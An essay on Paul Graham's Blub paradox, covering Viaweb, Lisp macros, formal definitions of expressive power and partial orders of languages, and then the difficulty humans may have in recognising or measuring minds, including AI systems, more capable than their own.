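# Paul Graham's Blub paradox and the difficulty of recognising minds greater than one's own

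## The Blub parable and the essay it comes from

The Blub paradox is the claim that programmers recognise when a programming language is weaker than their own, but see a stronger one as merely weird. The programmer and essayist Paul Graham made the claim in 2001. "Blub" is his invented name for a language of middling power, and it stands for whatever language a programmer is used to.

*Beating the Averages* (Graham, 2001) makes the claim while telling the story of Viaweb, which Graham and his friend Robert Morris started in the summer of 1995. Viaweb's software let people build online stores through a web browser, and Yahoo bought the company in 1998. The founders wrote most of the first version in Lisp, a language from the late 1950s that until then had been used mostly in universities and research laboratories.

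The essay began as a talk at the Franz Developer Symposium in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 25 March 2001, according to Graham's draft of 12 April. He put the text on his website. In a memoir, Graham (2021) recalls that it drew 30,000 page views in one day after somebody linked to it on Slashdot, a news site for programmers. He revised it in April 2003 and reprinted it in his book *Hackers & Painters* in 2004. The revisions are small, but one important change concerns Yahoo. In the draft he reported that all the Lisp code was still in place there. By 2003 Yahoo had replaced some of it, and he added a note to explain what had happened.

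### The puzzle and the parable

Graham starts from Eric Raymond's essay "How to Become a Hacker", which recommends Python and Java to beginners, then C and Perl, and finally Lisp for the truly serious, because learning it would make them better programmers even if they hardly ever used it. Graham notes that people recommend Latin on the same grounds, but Latin won't get you a job because nobody speaks it, whereas a computer will run any language its owner installs. He argues that a painter with a brush that made him paint better would use it in every picture, and asks why so few people write programs in Lisp if it makes programs better.

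Programmers used to have a practical reason for their choice of language. Desktop software had to fit closely with the operating system, so they wrote it in the operating system's language, usually C. Viaweb's programs ran only on its own servers, so the founders could use any language they liked. Since the practical reason no longer applied, Graham looks to the programmers themselves to explain their choice.

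Graham first asks the reader to accept that programming languages differ in power. Roughly, one language is more powerful than another if it lets programmers do things that the other could match only by containing an interpreter for it, meaning a program that reads and runs its code. Hardly anyone disputes that high-level languages are more powerful than machine language, the processor's raw numeric instructions, which programmers now leave to compilers to generate from more readable code. But high-level languages also differ from each other. Nobody would call Cobol, an old business language, as powerful as Python, and most Perl users would agree that Perl 5 is more powerful than Perl 4. Anyone who accepts that one high-level language can be more powerful than another should, special cases aside, want to use the most powerful one available.

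Blub sits in the middle of this range. A Blub programmer would never use machine language, and he can't see how anyone gets anything done in Cobol, which lacks some feature he relies on every day. He can tell that these languages are less powerful than Blub, but he doesn't recognise when a language is more powerful. To him, such languages are just odd, about as powerful as Blub but "with all this other hairy stuff thrown in as well". A programmer who uses one of them sees Blub the way the Blub programmer sees Cobol, because Blub lacks a feature he relies on. The same holds at every level, so Graham concludes by induction that only people who know the most powerful language can see all the differences. This assumes that there is a single most powerful language.

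The Blub paradox is a claim about an asymmetry of judgement. It isn't a paradox in the logician's sense, because nothing in it contradicts itself. The Blub programmer judges other languages by checking them for the features he works with. In a weaker language, he correctly finds that some are missing. A stronger language has them all, so he finds nothing missing and dismisses its other features as clutter. The puzzle is that he has no reason to feel less sure of the second judgement than of the first.

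### Thinking in Basic

None of this makes the Blub programmer stupid. Graham's explanation is that people think in their programming language, so that it shapes which solutions occur to them in the first place. He offers himself as the example. In high school he wrote programs in Basic, a simple language for beginners, and his Basic had no recursion. Recursion means that a procedure uses itself as one of its own steps. To find how much space a folder takes up on a disk, for instance, one can write:

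```
size(folder):
    add up the files lying loose in the folder
    add size(subfolder) for every subfolder
```

The last line calls the procedure it belongs to, and the process stops when it reaches folders with no subfolders. Without recursion, the programmer can keep a list of folders yet to visit and work through it, adding new ones as they turn up. This is clumsier, but somebody who has always kept such lists doesn't think of them as a substitute for anything. Graham says he was a whiz at Basic and didn't miss recursion.

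He was probably not exaggerating much. In the memoir Graham says that on his first home computer, which his father bought in about 1980, he wrote simple games, a program to predict how high his model rockets would fly, and a word processor that his father used to write at least one book. After writing these, he would have had little reason to think his tools inadequate.

Still, the memory supports only half of the parable, because it shows a programmer content without a feature he has never had, but not one dismissing a stronger language he has seen. Graham taught himself Lisp as a student at Cornell because he wanted to work on artificial intelligence, and Lisp was then the language of that field. He writes that it expanded his idea of what a program could be so quickly that it took him years to get a sense of the new limits. His interest in artificial intelligence gave him a reason to learn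 Lisp before he could judge it, whereas the Blub programmer has no such reason because Blub seems good enough to him.

### What Lisp had that the others lacked

Graham ranks Lisp as the most powerful programming language, and the feature he misses most in other languages is the macro, a program that writes or rewrites other code before that code runs.

In most languages a programmer types text, and the compiler turns it into a tree that records which operation applies to what. Lisp programmers more or less type the tree. In `(* 2 (+ 3 4))` the outer parentheses hold a multiplication, and the inner ones hold an addition whose result is multiplied by 2. This is why Lisp code looks strange, and also why macros work. The tree is a list of nested lists, and lists are ordinary Lisp data, so a Lisp program can take a piece of Lisp code apart and build a different piece from it.

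Macros let Lisp programmers add new constructions to the language without waiting for its designers. Suppose that Lisp had no `unless`, which Common Lisp in fact provides as a macro, and a programmer wanted to write `(unless closed (take-order))`. An ordinary function wouldn't work, because Lisp evaluates a function's arguments before running the function, so the program would take the order even if the shop was closed. A macro receives the code before it runs and rewrites it as `(if closed nil (take-order))`, which does nothing if the shop is closed and otherwise takes the order.

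Graham gives no example of a macro in the essay because, he says, it would look like gibberish to anyone who didn't know Lisp. *Lisp in Web-Based Applications* (Graham, 2001), another talk from that spring, describes a macro for making links. A web server ordinarily keeps no state between one page and the next, so most programmers of the time had each link name a script and pass it a few values. Viaweb's macro took a block of code, stored it with the values of its surrounding variables (a combination called a closure) in a table under a unique key, and produced a link with that key in its address. When the user clicked the link, the server found the code and ran it with those values. A shopkeeper editing an item could, for example, press "Change" beside a colour, pick a new one from a separate page, and return to the half-finished form. On a single ordinary form, he would have had to type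 a numeric colour code or search a menu of 256 barely distinguishable names.

In the essay, Graham says that macros made up about 20–25% of the source code of the Viaweb editor, which customers used to build their stores. Macros are harder to write than ordinary functions, and Lisp programmers consider it bad style to use them unnecessarily. He concludes that every macro was necessary, and so at least a fifth of the code was doing things that other languages can't easily do. The editor eventually grew to about 25,000 lines, so that share would be at least 5,000 lines.

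The last step of the argument is weak, because a job that needs a macro in Lisp may not be hard in another language. The other language may have the same facility built in, or a programmer may be able to get the same result by more routine means. Many of Viaweb's macros generated HTML, the code of web pages, and Graham's competitors generated HTML too, with C and Perl. His approach was tidier and easier to change, which matters a good deal in a young company, but that is a difference of convenience. The link macro supports his argument much better than the percentage of Viaweb's code that was macros does.

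### Viaweb as evidence

The rest of Graham's evidence is commercial. Viaweb had twenty to thirty competitors, and he says none of their software could match Viaweb's. When one of them announced a new feature, Viaweb could sometimes copy it within a day or two, before journalists had finished making their calls about it. The company had about 70 stores at the end of 1996, 500 at the end of 1997, and 1,070 users when Yahoo bought it six months later.

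Readers immediately questioned how much of this success was due to Lisp. One commenter on kovi's Slashdot post, *Using Lisp to beat your Competition*, attributed it to extremely good programmers working in a language they knew very well, on a problem that suited it. The founders' histories support this explanation. Morris had written the internet worm of 1988. Graham, who wrote the editor, had already published one book on Lisp and sent a second to the publisher in the summer the company began. The editor was also the only one of Viaweb's four eventual modules written in Lisp. The ordering system and the image generator were in C, and the back-office manager was mostly in Perl. Graham's memoir adds causes unrelated to programming languages. Viaweb charged $100 a month for a small store and $300 for a large one. The founders had set the price low largely out of ignorance, and it was "a constant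 thorn in the sides of competitors". Graham's training as a painter helped make the stores look respectable. The founders also built stores for customers by hand, which taught them about retail.

A fair test would give the same task to many programmers in several languages, and Prechelt had just run one. *An Empirical Comparison of Seven Programming Languages* (Prechelt, 2000) compared 80 programs that turned telephone numbers into strings of words from a dictionary. Those in Perl, Python, Rexx and Tcl took a median of 3.1 hours to write, and those in C, C++ and Java took 10.0. The first group's programmers were volunteers who reported their own hours, while the second group's were students under observation. After checking for this difference, Prechelt put the advantage at about a factor of two. So the choice of language can matter a lot, as Graham says. But Prechelt also concluded that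 differences between languages tend to be smaller than differences between programmers who use the same language, which makes a single company a poor test of a language. The study didn't include Lisp, but one of the Slashdot commenters quoted a repetition that did, which reported significantly shorter development times for Lisp than for C++ or Java.

Critics often cite Facebook as a counterexample to Graham's argument from Viaweb. *The Flub Paradox* (2015), a programmer's blog post, points out that Facebook took over its market with PHP, a language with a dismal reputation, and names talent and motivation as the most important causes of success, Graham's included. But by 2014 Facebook had moved nearly all its PHP code to Hack, its own language, which added, among many other features, checks to catch errors before a program runs. PHP didn't stop Facebook from winning, but the company's engineers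 plainly found it lacking and had the resources to build what they missed. Graham claimed only that the stronger language wins *other things being equal*. They weren't equal for either company, so neither Facebook's success nor Viaweb's can settle whether he was right.

The later history of the Lisp code looks at first like better evidence. In January 2003 Yahoo released a new version of the editor in C++ and Perl. *New World Record* (jjwiseman, 2003) reprinted Graham's messages to a mailing list about it. Graham wrote that Yahoo's engineers "literally had to write a Lisp interpreter" to translate the program, and even then had to drop some features that depended on closures. By his definition of power, this is what should happen when programmers translate a program from a stronger language into a weaker one.

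I would discount the interpreter, though, if Graham's own description of the software is right, and any reader of his other talk could do the same.

Every page that Viaweb produced came from a template, every template was a Lisp program, and a few customers had written their own. Any replacement for the editor had to keep those templates working, so it needed a Lisp interpreter regardless of the merits of C++. The lost features are stronger evidence. But Graham had left Yahoo in 1999, and he gave different accounts of the motives. In one message he said the reason was "entirely" that the engineers didn't understand Lisp and were afraid to learn it, and in another he said the driving force was managers who wanted programmers they could easily replace.

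People who know Lisp well and recognise its power have also given it up. The founders of the discussion site Reddit, which Graham's investment firm Y Combinator had funded, rewrote their Lisp program in Python in 2005. *Reddit Chooses Python Over Lisp* (jjwiseman, 2005) quotes their complaint that Lisp had too few widely used and tested libraries, the ready-made code that small teams rely on. Steve Huffman of Reddit added in the comments that the site kept going down, which Graham blamed on a bug in their version of Lisp.

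All of this bears on whether Lisp was the better tool. Viaweb offers almost no evidence of the asymmetry itself, because Graham took care never to mention Lisp in public while the company was running, and competitors who didn't know about it couldn't misjudge it. The engineers at Yahoo are a closer case, since they had a profitable Lisp program in front of them, but their fear of learning Lisp doesn't show that they thought it no more powerful than their own languages. Graham's best support may be some history he mentions only in passing. Lisp introduced garbage collection, the automatic recovery of memory that a program has finished with, in about 1960, and most programmers took decades to accept it. Blub programmers would behave that way, but so would sensible people while computers were too slow to spare the time for garbage collection.

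## Whether programming languages can be ranked by power

The Blub paradox assumes that programming languages can be ranked by power. An old reason to doubt this is that nearly all languages in ordinary use are Turing equivalent, meaning that each can compute whatever the others can, given enough time and memory. For example, a programmer can write a Lisp interpreter in Cobol and use it to run any Lisp program.

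Graham answered this objection in a footnote that was already in the April 2001 draft. He accepts the equivalence but says it isn't the kind of power programmers care about, since no one wants to program a Turing machine (Alan Turing's bare mathematical model of a computer). With his interpreter test, he tries to describe the kind they do care about, though he says it may not be formally definable. An operator that removes spaces from strings probably doesn't count, because anyone can write a subroutine that does the same, but recursion does, because library functions are unlikely to supply it.

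His own example shows where the test is imprecise. A programmer without recursion can still measure a folder's size by keeping a list of the folders yet to visit, without writing anything close to an interpreter. But he can't put that list in a library and use recursion from then on, so he has to design each program around its own list.

A year later, Graham (2002) proposed a measure in *Succinctness is Power*. He argued that high-level languages exist to make programs smaller, so the most powerful language is the one that makes them smallest. He would measure size by counting elements, the nodes of a tree representing the program, rather than lines or characters. He didn't expect accurate comparisons, because studies set small problems in advance, while he thought the real test of a language was what new things people could write in it. In the end he would judge a language by whether it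 feels restrictive, which he said happens mostly when it makes a programmer write something longer than the program in his head. By this standard, Blub will never feel restrictive to the Blub programmer, who thinks in Blub and has no shorter program in his head. Counting elements is the better proposal, because the Blub programmer could at least count them in somebody else's program.

### Felleisen's definition

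Matthias Felleisen had formally defined expressive power ten years earlier, in *On the Expressive Power of Programming Languages* (1991). Under his definition, a feature is only a convenience if a fixed pattern of other code can replace each use of it without changes to the rest of the program. If removing the feature means reorganising the whole program, it adds expressive power.

One of his conveniences is the loop `repeat S until E`, which a programmer can always replace with `S; while not E do S`. *Capturing the Future by Replaying the Past* (2017) has an example that looks just as easy but isn't:

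```
for (i = 0; i < 10; i++) { body }

i = 0;
while (i < 10) { body; i++; }
```

The two loops usually do the same thing, but they can differ if the body contains `continue`, a command to skip to the next round. The first loop still adds one to `i`, while in the second `continue` skips `i++`, so the loop can run forever. To fix this, the programmer has to change every `continue` in the body, so the rewriting is no longer local.

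More exactly, let L be a language with the feature F, and let L₀ be the same language without it. L₀ can *macro-express* F if there is a translation φ from L to L₀ that meets three conditions:

- φ keeps every construction of L₀ as it is and translates only the parts inside it.
- There is one fixed template A, written in L₀, such that φ(F(e₁, …, eₙ)) = A(φ(e₁), …, φ(eₙ)).
- For every program P, φ(P) terminates if and only if P does.

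Checking whether programs terminate is usually enough to tell apart two that behave differently. If they give different numbers, one can add a line to both that loops forever on one number and stops on the other.

These conditions rule out interpreters. Felleisen notes that if a translation could change a program from the top down, it could encode the whole program as a number and pass it to an interpreter, so any general-purpose language could express any feature. Graham treats the need for an interpreter as the sign of a missing feature, while Felleisen forbids the interpreter and asks what programmers can do without it.

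The `unless` macro adds nothing to Lisp's expressive power under Felleisen's definition, because each use can be rewritten locally into `if`. The same is true of any construction that a programmer can define with a simple template. Such macros may still make programs much shorter, and so make Lisp more powerful by Graham's 2002 measure.

### How to show that a feature adds power

Finding one template is enough to show that a feature is a convenience, but showing that it adds power requires ruling out every possible template. Felleisen proved a theorem for doing this. Two pieces of code are interchangeable if swapping one for the other never affects whether the surrounding program terminates. If adding a feature to a language means that two previously interchangeable pieces of code no longer are, then no template for that feature exists.

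The proof is by contradiction. Suppose there were a template. Some program uses the new feature to tell the two pieces apart, and the template would translate that program into the old language. The two pieces don't use the new feature, so the translation would leave them unchanged, and the translated program would still tell them apart. But the two pieces are interchangeable in the old language, so no such template can exist.

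Assignment, the command that changes the value of a variable, is a good example. Consider `f() + f()` and `2 * f()` in a language without assignment, and without other sources of variation such as random numbers. The procedure `f` can't keep a record of earlier calls, so it returns the same number each time, and the two expressions always agree. Now add assignment:

```
n = 0
f():
    n = n + 1
    return n
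```

If a procedure `f` uses assignment to return 1 on its first call and 2 on its second, `f() + f()` gives 3, while `2 * f()` in a fresh run gives 2. These expressions were interchangeable before assignment was added to the language. Because assignment makes their results differ, no local rewriting can replace assignment.

A programmer can still count without assignment. Felleisen describes a procedure that handles transactions and keeps a tally of them. Assignment lets the procedure store the tally internally, so the code that calls it doesn't have to handle the tally. Without assignment, every caller has to help maintain the tally, and even after simplification each call includes the instruction to add one. From examples like this he drew his "Conciseness Conjecture" that programs in more expressive languages contain fewer such repeated patterns if they use the extra features sensibly.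 This is close to Graham's hypothesis about succinctness, but Felleisen left it as a conjecture because he had no good definition of a pattern or of sensible use.

### What added power takes away

In the language without assignment, a reader can treat `f() + f()` as `2 * f()`, and a compiler can do the same to save a call. Once the language has assignment, both must first check `f` and everything it calls, even if the programmer never used assignment. Felleisen concludes that gains in expressive power tend to come with losses of this kind, though he also proved that some features add power while leaving all previously interchangeable expressions interchangeable.

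The newsgroup post *Is contextual equivalence of a language with quote and eval, like Scheme* (DAY, 2012) describes a theorem of Mitchell Wand's about an extreme case. Wand added fexprs to the lambda calculus, a minimal language made of functions. A fexpr receives the code of its arguments rather than their values, so it can tell `2 + 2` from `4`. After this addition, two pieces of code are interchangeable only if they are identical except for the names of their variables.

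Some programmers therefore want less power. Luke Plant, in *We need less powerful languages*, argues that a language gives freedom to the people writing in it by taking it from the people and tools that have to read the result. He uses "power" loosely to mean the writer's freedom, but his examples show the same trade-off. Plant is a core developer of Django, a toolkit for building websites in Python. Django uses patterns to match a web address such as `/kittens/23/` to the procedure that displays kitten number 23. It can also work backwards from the procedure and the number to the address, which is how it generates links. It can do this only because the patterns are written in a limited notation. If developers could replace the patterns with any Python code they liked, they would have more freedom, but Django could no longer work backwards.

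Plant's other example is a small language for listing the files that belong in a Python package. The computer carries out its commands in order, so an author can exclude a folder and then add back the images in it. But a command to exclude files does nothing if it comes first, and Plant found published projects that had made this mistake. He downloaded 250 of these lists and found none that used the extra power.

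Plant observes that his advice is almost the exact opposite of Graham's, which was to use the most powerful language available, other things being equal. I think other things will seldom be equal if more powerful languages usually offer fewer guarantees. That trade-off also means that a programmer may recognise a language's power and still avoid it. Rodgers points out in *On the expressive power of programming languages* that someone may know that assignment adds expressive power and choose a language without it for that reason.

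### Languages that neither outrank nor equal each other

Graham's essay describes programming languages as a continuum, but a footnote allows that they may form a lattice that narrows toward the top. Graham says all that matters is that there is "at least a partial order", in which not every pair of languages has to be comparable.

Suppose a language called Red has features *a* and *b*, and another called Green has *a* and *c*. The Red programmer can't see how anyone gets anything done in Green without *b*, and he takes *c*, which he has never needed, for clutter. So he ranks Green below Red, and the Green programmer ranks Red below Green in the same way. Both are wrong to rank the other language as less powerful, though the parable says that programmers judge well when they look down at weaker languages. The lack of *b* shows that Green isn't at least as powerful as Red, but it doesn't show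 that Green is less powerful.

Thielecke (2001), in *Contrasting Exceptions and Continuations*, gives a real pair like this by adding either exceptions or continuations to a simple language without assignment. An exception abandons the work in progress and jumps to code that deals with the problem. A continuation is the program's remaining work, saved so that the program can jump back to it, more than once if needed. Thielecke proved that one pair of expressions stays interchangeable with exceptions but not with continuations, and that the reverse holds for another pair. By Felleisen's theorem, neither feature can macro-express the other.

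The dispute over types is a more familiar case. A statically typed language checks before a program runs that it won't, for example, try to multiply a name by a date, while a dynamically typed language checks as the program runs. In *All Languages are Equal (but Different)*, Llogiq argues that each is more powerful in one sense. Static types let programmers enforce constraints that they could otherwise only document. Dynamic typing lets them run valid programs that a static checker would reject because it couldn't prove them valid. Graham gives one side's view in his essay on succinctness, where he says that people used to dynamic typing find it unbearable to go back to declaring the type of every variable.

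Even where two features have a definite relation, it may not carry over to whole languages. Felleisen compared two ways of passing an argument to a procedure. Call by value evaluates the argument before the procedure starts, while call by name evaluates it only when the procedure uses it. Neither can express the other. He then gave both languages `begin`, which evaluates one expression, discards the result and evaluates another. The call-by-name language could now imitate call by value by using `begin` to evaluate the argument first. The call-by-value language gained nothing, because it could already do what `begin` does. Felleisen warns that informal claims about which feature can express which are dangerous, because adding the same feature to two languages can make one more expressive than the other.

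### The induction

Graham's induction goes up one level at a time, so it requires levels and a highest one. A partial order is enough for the claim that some languages are more powerful than others, but not for the induction. If Red and Green are the only languages, nobody is at the top. Someone could try to build a language with *a*, *b* and *c*, but some features are incompatible. If *b* is assignment and *c* is the guarantee that `f() + f()` always equals `2 * f()`, no language can have both.

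*The Flub Paradox* rejects the induction on the grounds that there is no most powerful language. It argues that languages differ in many dimensions, which people like to reduce to a single ranking. This doesn't quite rule out a most powerful language, since one language might be the best in every dimension. A commenter under the post made much the same reply, saying that an advantage in language design doesn't always bring a disadvantage. The argument also requires that some advantages exclude each other, and assignment is an example.

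Even if there were a most powerful language, Lisp programmers couldn't use Graham's method to establish that it was Lisp. He supports his ranking by saying that the other four languages on Raymond's list lack macros. At most, this shows that none of the four is as powerful as Lisp. By his account, a more powerful language would look to a Lisp programmer like Lisp with some odd additions.

Reasonably Polymorphic's *The Co-Blub Paradox* puts two languages above Lisp: Haskell, which restricts side effects such as assignment, and Agda, in which programmers can prove that their programs are correct. The post describes Agda only as the furthest its author has got. There is also little agreement about what power means, since the post treats a restriction on assignment as a gain, while Felleisen treats assignment itself as one.

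The post mainly adds that knowing a weaker language can hinder a programmer in a stronger one. Java programmers, for instance, learned to wrap behaviour in an object so they could pass it around, but in Lisp they could pass a function directly. Those who keep building wrappers in Lisp will gain little from switching. If this is right, a short trial of a stronger language may only confirm a programmer's low opinion of it. The evidence is one programmer's experience over two decades, but it fits the parable well.

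Graham also goes too far when he says that only programmers who know the most powerful language can be trusted to compare languages. A programmer who knows both Perl 4 and Perl 5 can see what the newer version adds without having heard of Lisp. Formal comparisons don't depend on knowing the most powerful language either. In *Expressive power of one-shot control operators and coroutines*, Kobayashi and Kameyama (2026) compared coroutines, which are procedures that can pause and later resume where they stopped, with one-shot effect handlers, which can interrupt a computation and resume it at most once. Using only the definitions of these features, they proved that coroutines can macro-express the handlers but not vice versa.

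Graham's asymmetry still holds between two languages when one has everything in the other plus a feature that local rewriting can't supply. This doesn't require a most powerful language or a ranking of all the others. But it covers fewer disputes than Graham supposed, because whole languages such as Lisp and Python usually each have such features that the other lacks. And if Felleisen's conjecture is right, the patterns that a programmer keeps writing out by hand in the weaker language give him some evidence of what he lacks.

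## From programming languages to minds

Replacing the languages in Graham's parable with minds turns it into a claim about recognising intelligence. The programmer's own language becomes the judge's way of thinking. Just as the programmer notices a feature missing from Cobol, the judge notices at once when a weaker mind lacks an ability he has. The "hairy stuff" in a stronger language corresponds to behaviour that the judge sees no reason for, such as a remark that seems irrelevant or a step in a plan that seems to achieve nothing. He attributes it to eccentricity or error. Applied to AI, this suggests that people may overlook or underrate superhuman intelligence, defined here as ability beyond that of the best humans in at least one field.

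No well-known work seems to apply the Blub paradox to AI by name, and the writers who come closest don't mention Graham. Judging a mind also differs from judging a language. A Blub programmer can read about the features he dismisses in the stronger language's manual, but minds don't come with manuals, so a judge has to infer their abilities from what they do.

In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim imagines an AI system that finds cancers on scans where no human can see them. Suppose that 50 patients in a thousand have a cancer that radiologists can see, and another 10 have one that they can't. A system that flags exactly those 60 makes no mistakes, but a hospital that grades it against its radiologists will record 10 false alarms. A system that copied the radiologists would get a perfect score. The hospital judges the system by what humans can see, much as the Blub programmer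 judges other languages by Blub's features. Manheim notes that the hidden cancers would eventually become visible to doctors, but he doubts that anyone would go back and check.

### Noticing a greater mind and measuring the gap

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, gave a related example in *The Level Above Mine* (2008). He lent Mike Li a book on probability theory by the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Li later compared Jaynes to a thousand-year-old vampire, because vampires in fantasy novels grow more powerful with age. Yudkowsky asked whether he gave Li the same impression, and Li awkwardly said no.

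Yudkowsky argues that people generally can't tell apart levels too far above their own. As an example, he recalls someone earnestly telling him that he was really bright and ought to go to college. He suggests that anything more than about one standard deviation above a person may start to blur together, though he calls this a "cool-sounding wild guess". On an IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, someone who scores 100 would then have trouble telling 120 from 150.

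In a follow-up post, *Above-Average AI Scientists* (2008), Yudkowsky applied the rule to AI researchers. He thought, from their writing, that John McCarthy and Peter Norvig were well above most of the people then trying to build human-level AI. But he warned that readers who think anyone with a PhD is really bright couldn't see this. He also asked whether the best physicist in ancient Greece could have imagined Newton, since that physicist had nobody above him to remind him that higher levels were possible.

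Graham and Yudkowsky describe different failures. Graham's programmer doesn't notice that Lisp is above Blub, while Yudkowsky's judge may notice that someone is above him but can't tell how far. Li noticed that Jaynes was exceptional and even placed him above Yudkowsky, so either Li was close enough to their level to see the difference, or levels above one's own blur together less than the rule suggests. The anecdote can't settle which, because Li may have been responding partly to Jaynes's reputation or his confident prose.

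Someone who makes Graham's mistake about AI will dismiss a superhuman system. Someone who makes only Yudkowsky's will take it seriously, but may see little difference between a system slightly better than the best human experts and one vastly better.

### Students who graded other students

Psychologists have tested something close to the parable on people. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argued that people who lack the knowledge to do a task well also lack what they need to recognise when someone else has done it well. They gave 84 Cornell undergraduates a 20-question grammar test. For each question, the students had to decide whether an underlined phrase was correct or should be replaced by one of four rewordings.

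Four to six weeks later, the 17 students in the bottom quarter and the 19 in the top quarter came back. Each read five other students' tests, which had the same average and spread of scores as the whole group's, and estimated how many answers were right. The estimates had an average correlation with the true scores of 0.37 for the low scorers and 0.66 for the high scorers, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The low scorers were off by about 3.5 questions per test and the high scorers by about 1.8.

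The students then looked at their own tests again. The high scorers raised their estimates of their own rank because they had seen that others did worse than they had assumed. The low scorers had just read tests that were mostly better than theirs, but they didn't lower their estimates. They were rather like a Blub programmer who has looked at some Lisp and still rates Blub as highly as before.

Still, a correlation of 0.37 means that the low scorers saw part of the difference. The experiment also can't show whether it is harder to judge people more skilled than oneself than people less skilled. The low scorers had averaged 9.2 right answers and the whole group 13.3, so they were mostly grading people who had done better than they had. The high scorers had averaged 16.4 and were mostly grading people who had done worse. They may have graded more accurately because of this, or because they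 knew more grammar.

The study is better known for how the students rated themselves, a pattern now called the Dunning–Kruger effect. On average, the low scorers did better than 10% of the students but thought they had done better than 61%, while the high scorers did better than 89% and thought they had done better than 70%. Critics object that this pattern can arise even if poor performers are no worse than others at judging themselves. If every student had guessed 66%, regardless of their score, the low scorers would have overestimated themselves by 56 points and the high scorers would have underestimated themselves by 23, which is close to the real errors of 51 and 19.

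Kruger and Dunning anticipated part of this objection. They accepted that when people's estimates match their scores only loosely, those at the bottom will almost inevitably overestimate themselves. But they argued that this alone would produce errors of the same size at the top. Their reply isn't enough, because if people also tend to think themselves above average, the errors will be larger at the bottom, as the example of the common guess shows.

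Fortune (2023) adds that comparing ranks exaggerates the error. In Kruger and Dunning's logic test, the bottom quarter overestimated their rank by about 50 percentage points but their score by only 23% of the test. They thought they had answered 14.2 of the 20 questions correctly, when they had answered 9.6. Dunning replied to his critics in an October 2025 talk, printed in *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (Patton and Dunning, 2026). He said that other researchers have examined the effect using established methods of correcting for statistical noise. The dispute matters less for the grading experiment, in which students judged other people's work.

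Dunning later studied how people judge the best performers. In SmartPlanet's *Q&A*, he describes testing people's logical reasoning and then showing them other people's answers, which ranged from terrible to perfect. Everybody recognised the poor performers, such as someone with 4 right out of 20. But on average they thought someone with all 20 right had only 12 or 13. Offering them up to $50 for correct estimates didn't help. *On Identifying Human Capital*, a review of research on such judgements, likewise concludes that most people fail to recognise genius and superior ideas because their own expertise is flawed.

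Dunning's explanation is that when a judge sees a correct answer that differs from his own, he takes it for a mistake. To see how this could produce his results, suppose that a test has 20 questions with five options each, and that a judge who would get 12 right uses his own answers as the key. He gives a perfect test 12, because it matches his answers only where he is right. Someone who guesses at random gets 4 right on average, and also matches 4 of the judge's answers on average, because a random guess has a one-in-five chance of matching any answer, right or wrong. So on average the judge scores the guesser correctly, however many of his own answers are wrong.

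If people's mistakes are unrelated to each other, the judge gives about 8 to someone who has 12 right. He ranks people with 4, 12 and 20 right answers in the correct order, but the gaps between the scores he gives them are only half the real gaps, which resembles Yudkowsky's blurring. When he grades his own test by the same key, he gives himself 20 and ranks himself above the perfect scorer, which is the mistake Graham describes. Real judges have more doubts about their own answers. The students in the 1999 logic test, for example, thought on average that they had 13.3 right.

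The Blub programmer is also content with Blub because he doesn't know what he is missing. Dunning (2011), in *The Dunning–Kruger Effect*, describes an experiment he ran with Deanna Caputo. Participants looked for words in three grids of letters, some of which contained many more words than others. When they rated their performance, they took no account of how many words they had missed until the experimenters told them the number.

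None of these experiments involved anything that looked weird. Dunning's example of something that did is the film *Vertigo*, which flopped on release and decades later came first in a British Film Institute poll. He says people took a while to recognise its oddness as innovation. But he chose the film with hindsight, and plenty of odd films that flop are simply bad.

General intelligence is harder to judge than a test paper. *Intelligent people are better judges of the intelligence of others* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a German study in which Christoph Heine and colleagues had 198 people watch one-minute videos of 50 strangers and rate each stranger's intelligence. The strangers did tasks such as reading a weather report aloud or explaining the word "symmetry". More intelligent judges were slightly more accurate. According to *The good judge of intelligence*, a summary on a test company's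 forum, none of the correlations between the judges' traits and their accuracy was stronger than 0.23, so a judge's intelligence accounted for at most about 5% of the variation in accuracy. Even acquaintances judge each other's intelligence poorly. *Twins Assessing Their Own and Parental Intelligence* cites a correlation of only 0.29 between their ratings and measured intelligence.

The good judges in Heine's study relied on how clearly the strangers spoke and what they said. Both correlate with intelligence in people, but not necessarily in machines.

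All of this evidence comes from humans judging humans. The researchers could measure the errors only because they had answer keys or intelligence tests they trusted, and nobody has an answer key for everything a superhuman mind might know. People who judge by their own answers would presumably miss superiority beyond the human range too, but the experiments can't show how much they would miss. A very large gap might be easier to notice, even if it is harder to measure.

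### Whether people could learn what a greater mind knows

A Blub programmer can correct his mistake by learning Lisp, as Graham did, and seeing what Blub lacks. People may be unable to do the same with a greater mind. The case for Lisp relies heavily on programmers who have used both kinds of language, but no human has had a superhuman mind to compare with their own.

Some people think the gap is smaller than this suggests. The LessWrong forum post *Why do people think humans are stupid* objects to the idea that humans would be like ants or earthworms beside a superintelligence. It suggests that the median human may well be closer to the best mind possible with limited resources than to a honeybee, because the human brain seems to be a universal learner. It argues that the concepts nobody can fully grasp seem to be those too large for working memory, which holds the few things a person can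 keep in mind at once, and that people can extend working memory with pen and paper or a computer.

This resembles the argument that all Turing-equivalent languages are equally powerful, and it has the same weakness. Two minds that could in principle think the same thoughts may still differ greatly in speed, memory and skill. Notes extend a person's memory, but he has to read them. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel 2026) lists slow reading among the limits of human thought compared with machines, along with a very small working memory and the quick loss of facts and skills. At two minutes a page, someone would need about 17 years of full-time work to read a proof of a million pages, and he would have forgotten the beginning long before the end. Even if he checked every step, he might not see why the proof worked, just as a Cobol programmer can run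 Lisp programs through an interpreter without learning to think in Lisp.

A reader commenting on *Why do people think humans are stupid* argues that humans may be close to the minimum intelligence needed to build a civilisation. Slightly less intelligent hominids lived for millions of years without building one, so there is no reason to think that the first species to succeed was near the upper limit of intelligence. The human brain could still be a universal learner, but a very slow one.

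If human thought is universal, people could understand anything a greater mind understands, given enough time and the right tools. Their position would then be more like the Blub programmer's. But a plan that takes 17 years to understand will still look strange to someone who has to judge it today.

### Strange minds

The analogy also assumes that one mind can be greater than another overall. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, deny that intelligence lies on a single scale. They define it as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. There are many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count.

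Suppose a person scores 3 for arithmetic and 9 for visual understanding, while a machine scores 10 and 4. If both abilities count equally, the machine has the higher average, 7 to 6. If visual understanding counts double, the person has the higher average, 7 to 6. Minds, like programming languages, may therefore be only partially ordered.

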